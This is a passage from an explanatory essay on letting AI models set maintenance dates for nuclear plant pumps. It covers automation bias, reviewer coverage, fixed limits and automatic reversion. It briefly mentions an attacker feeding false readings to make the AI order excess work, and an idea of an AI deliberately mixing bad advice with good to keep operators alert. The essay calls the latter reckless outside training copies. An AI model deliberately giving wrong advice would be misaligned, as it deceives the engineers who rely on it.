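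The volume of reviews is a stronger argument. Suppose a model recalculates 2,000 maintenance dates a month and each takes half an hour to review carefully. The reviews would take 1,000 hours a month, the full-time work of more than six engineers. A plant would probably approve the dates in batches instead, making approval a formality.

Supporters can also argue that software is more consistent than people. Two engineers may disagree about the same vibration plot, and one engineer may judge it differently on a busy day. Bye notes that machine-learning algorithms can be validated to a certain extent to give the same output for the same input. He does not extend this to large language models, which can invent facts. But a consistent model will also repeat the same mistake on every identical pump, whereas two engineers might make different ones.

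Human decisions aren't perfect, so it would be unreasonable to expect perfection from an AI. According to Nuclear News, participants in RegLab's first cycle considered using knowledge of human decisions to set expectations for AI decisions. A plant could do this by giving its engineers and the model the same old records, with the outcomes hidden, and comparing their choices. The records would need to include enough real faults, however, and those for standby pumps rarely do.

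### The case for keeping it

The licensee is legally accountable for its maintenance dates, whether an employee or its software picks them. Accountability is the usual argument for human approval, but it does not require an employee to sign off on every date. It does require named people to approve the limits, have the power to switch the system off, and answer for the results.

People may also have information that is missing from the model's data. A mechanic may have heard that another plant received a bad batch of seals, or an operator may have noticed oil under the pump. An engineer who approves dates from a desk, using the same data as the model, lacks this information. The plant would gain more by sending that engineer to look at the pump.

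Human approval could also stop one mistake from spreading to both trains, but only if the reviews are independent. If the same engineer approves both pumps' dates from the same screen on the same morning, a faulty software update could cause the same error in both reviews.

The loss of skill is harder to answer. ONR considers it particularly important where people keep the final decision or have to take over when the AI is unavailable. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored a system will be able to step in. This concern is usually raised against autonomy, but it also applies to human approval, because engineers who only approve diagnoses get no practice in making them.

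A plant can slow this loss by having engineers diagnose some pumps without the model and by training them on past faults. According to NEA, RegLab's recommendations include better training for AI developers and nuclear users. Bye also raises what he calls a wild idea, that an AI could deliberately mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. Doing this with a real pump's schedule would be reckless, but a plant could do it safely in a training copy of the software.

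Bye thinks oversight should be easier in maintenance than in the control room because engineers have more time to consider the consequences. But the extra time helps only if the reviewer has something useful to check, and Bye also warns that maintenance can introduce hidden failures that affect safety later.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Both errors have appeared in experiments with pilots and doctors. The first is more dangerous in maintenance, because an engineer who sees no alarm may agree to postpone a test that would have revealed the fault.

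Mistakes in this work would also be rare, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose a fleet has 100 pumps like the illustrative one, and every quarter a model recommends whether to postpone each pump's test. Together, the pumps develop about 0.9 faults a year. If the model misses a quarter of these, it wrongly clears a faulty pump about once every four and a half years. By then, the reviewer will have seen around 1,800 recommendations, and anyone would find it hard to examine the next one as carefully as the first.

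Adelard warns that designers can't assume a human operator will step in when an AI's output is plausible but wrong.

The value of a reviewer can be put into the coverage formula. If the model catches a fraction c of developing faults, and the reviewer catches a fraction r of those the model misses, then:

combined coverage = c + (1 − c)r

Moving from quarterly to yearly tests requires 75 percent coverage. If the model catches 60 percent of faults, the reviewer would have to catch at least 37.5 percent of those it misses. A reviewer might manage this by checking oil samples and visiting the pump, but one who sees only the model's inputs can't find faults that leave no trace in them.

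A reviewer's performance is fairly easy to measure, unlike a model's coverage. The plant could insert false recommendations into the reviewer's queue and, if the reviewer approved any, cancel them before they took effect. If the plant inserted four and the reviewer rejected them all, the plant could be 95 percent confident that the reviewer catches at least 37.5 percent of such errors. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, and the reviewer should not know when to expect them.

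Idaho National Laboratory has studied what makes engineers trust such recommendations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype display for a maintenance model and a survey of people at a nuclear instrumentation conference. The researchers concluded from the responses that people would likely be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, as long as the display gave them enough information to trust it.

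This is encouraging if the goal is for engineers to use the software, but less so if they are also expected to catch its mistakes. A display that makes good and bad recommendations look equally well supported could increase trust in both. Bye makes a similar distinction between trust, the user's attitude, and trustworthiness, a property of the system, since people can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right.

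The 2023 report also proposes an experiment to test whether machine-learning models improve people's decisions. It would compare a display that includes a recommendation with one that doesn't. This would be more informative than asking people how comfortable they feel, especially if some of the recommendations were wrong.

The next year, the laboratory tested a later version of the display, called VIPER. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with subject experts and user research at an event organized by PSEG, which operates Salem and Hope Creek. At the event, the team explored how much information, and what kind, people need before they trust a recommendation. The evaluation also used standard questionnaires on mental workload, ease of use and awareness of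 the situation. The team incorporated several of the findings into VIPER.

Both studies used circulating water systems, which are not safety-related. Questionnaires like these can show whether engineers find a display clear and manageable. A plant would also need data on how often its engineers reject wrong recommendations before it could count human approval as a safety measure.

Some of VIPER's features could help with that. It shows the operating log alongside its forecasts, so an engineer can see when a sudden change came from someone switching off a pump. It can also combine several models by voting. Suppose three models estimate the chance of a fault at 90, 40 and 40 percent. A simple majority vote would classify the machine as healthy, but the average is 57 percent, which points to a fault. An engineer who sees this disagreement, rather than only the word "healthy", has a reason to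 investigate.

The 2023 report also describes a "trust but verify" approach, based on the observation that nuclear plant staff don't rely on a single source of data. For a pump, that could mean asking the engineer for an independent assessment before showing them the model's proposed maintenance date. This takes longer, so a plant could do it only for a small number of important decisions. The joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) has a section on human and organizational factors. The regulators call for "the right balance of trust" between people and AI systems, as reported by Kraev (2024) in *Nuclear Regulators Call For 'Right Balance Of Trust' With Human Operators*.

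### A scheme with fixed limits

A plant could combine the speed of an AI with human control by having people approve the limits instead of the individual dates. For the illustrative pump, which staff now test every three months, the rules might be:

- The default is a test every three months. Any postponement lapses unless an approved version of the model renews it using valid data.
- The AI can postpone a test to no later than six months after the last completed one.
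- The AI can bring a test forward, but needs a person's approval to schedule one within a month of the last.
- Only one of the two trains can have postponed tests. The other stays on the three-month schedule until the plant's panel decides otherwise.
- Conventional software, separate from the model, enforces these limits.

The AI would have access only to the test date, so it could not change its alarm threshold, the limits or the record of completed tests. Bye calls this kind of restriction confinement, and argues that a system with limited inputs and outputs can be tested for its intended use. The model would also have to stay frozen between approved updates. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that assuring a system that keeps learning in service is likely infeasible in most cases.

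The six-month limit has to be absolute. The usual 25 percent extension for US surveillance tests would lengthen it to seven and a half months, which is slightly too long for an unmonitored pump to meet the 0.003 unavailability in the British safety case example.

Extending only one train's interval protects against shared faults. The table uses the earlier example, in which 5 percent of each pump's faults also disable the other. It shows how often hidden faults would disable both pumps at once if the model detected nothing and staff tested the two pumps on the same day whenever both were due.

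| Test intervals | Chance that both pumps are down | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both every 3 months | 56 in a million | 8 |
| One every 6 months, one every 3 months | 58 in a million | 6 |
| Both every 6 months | 116 in a million | 4 |

Extending the maintenance interval on one train gives the plant half of the possible savings with almost no increase in this risk, even if the model is useless, while extending it on both doubles the risk. These figures assume that longer idle periods don't create new faults and that the quarterly test can reveal faults shared by both trains.

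Automatic reversion returns the pump to its three-month schedule when the monitoring becomes unreliable. It should happen when a sensor fails, the readings fall outside the range of the training data, someone changes the model, or a test finds a fault that the model missed. A missed fault should trigger reversion for every pump that uses the same model, not just the one that failed.

A pump that reverts to a three-month test interval four months after its last test is already a month overdue. If a broken data link affects 40 pumps at once, staff could have 40 overdue tests. Rushing them would raise the chance of a mistake, such as taking both trains of a system out of service. The plant should therefore agree in advance on how long overdue tests can wait and which to do first. There is no need to rush, because waiting another 30 days adds only about 0.0007 to the illustrative pump's chance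 of having a hidden fault by the end of the wait.

Under US rules, a licensee could probably try a scheme like this on overhaul dates without prior NRC approval, but would probably need a license amendment to use it for surveillance tests. A British licensee could put the six-month maximum in its maintenance schedule and justify the scheme in its safety case.

### The harm from too much maintenance

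Letting an AI bring work forward carries a risk, even though it seems cautious, because every test and overhaul takes equipment out of service. The next table compares the illustrative pump's mean unavailability in several situations, without counting mistakes made during the work.

| Situation | Mean unavailability |
|---|---|
| Test every 6 months, model catches half of developing faults | 0.0016 |
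| Test every 3 months, no monitoring | 0.0020 |
| Test every 6 months, model catches nothing | 0.0026 |
| Test every month because of false alarms | 0.0031 |
| Test every 3 months, plus one unnecessary 72-hour overhaul a year | 0.0102 |
| Test every week because of false alarms | 0.0120 |

A model that detected nothing would therefore do less harm under the six-month limit than one that ordered an unnecessary overhaul every year, so the scheme needs a minimum interval as well as a maximum. It also needs separate rules for overhauls. The AI could order an inspection or an oil sample by itself, but a person should approve opening the pump.

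Overhauls can also introduce faults. Suppose one in 100 leaves a fault that nobody finds until the next quarterly test. One unnecessary overhaul a year would then add another 0.0025 to the pump's unavailability, which is more than its total unavailability under the original schedule.

If an AI can bring work forward, an attacker could feed it false readings to make it order work on many pumps at once. The plant can prevent this by limiting how many jobs the AI can bring forward in a week and using conventional software to block any date that would take both trains out of service.

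The scheme does not protect against faults that neither the model nor the test can find. It may also do little for a plant if nearly every test ends up at the six-month limit, because the plant could get the same savings by asking for a fixed six-month schedule on one train. In that case, the AI is worth having only if it also brings some tests forward and those tests find real faults, so the plant should count how often they do.

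Even with no monitoring, a single pump like the illustrative one has about a 92 percent chance of going ten years without a fault, so years without a failure would not prove that the model works. Managers may still see them as proof and be tempted to raise the limit.
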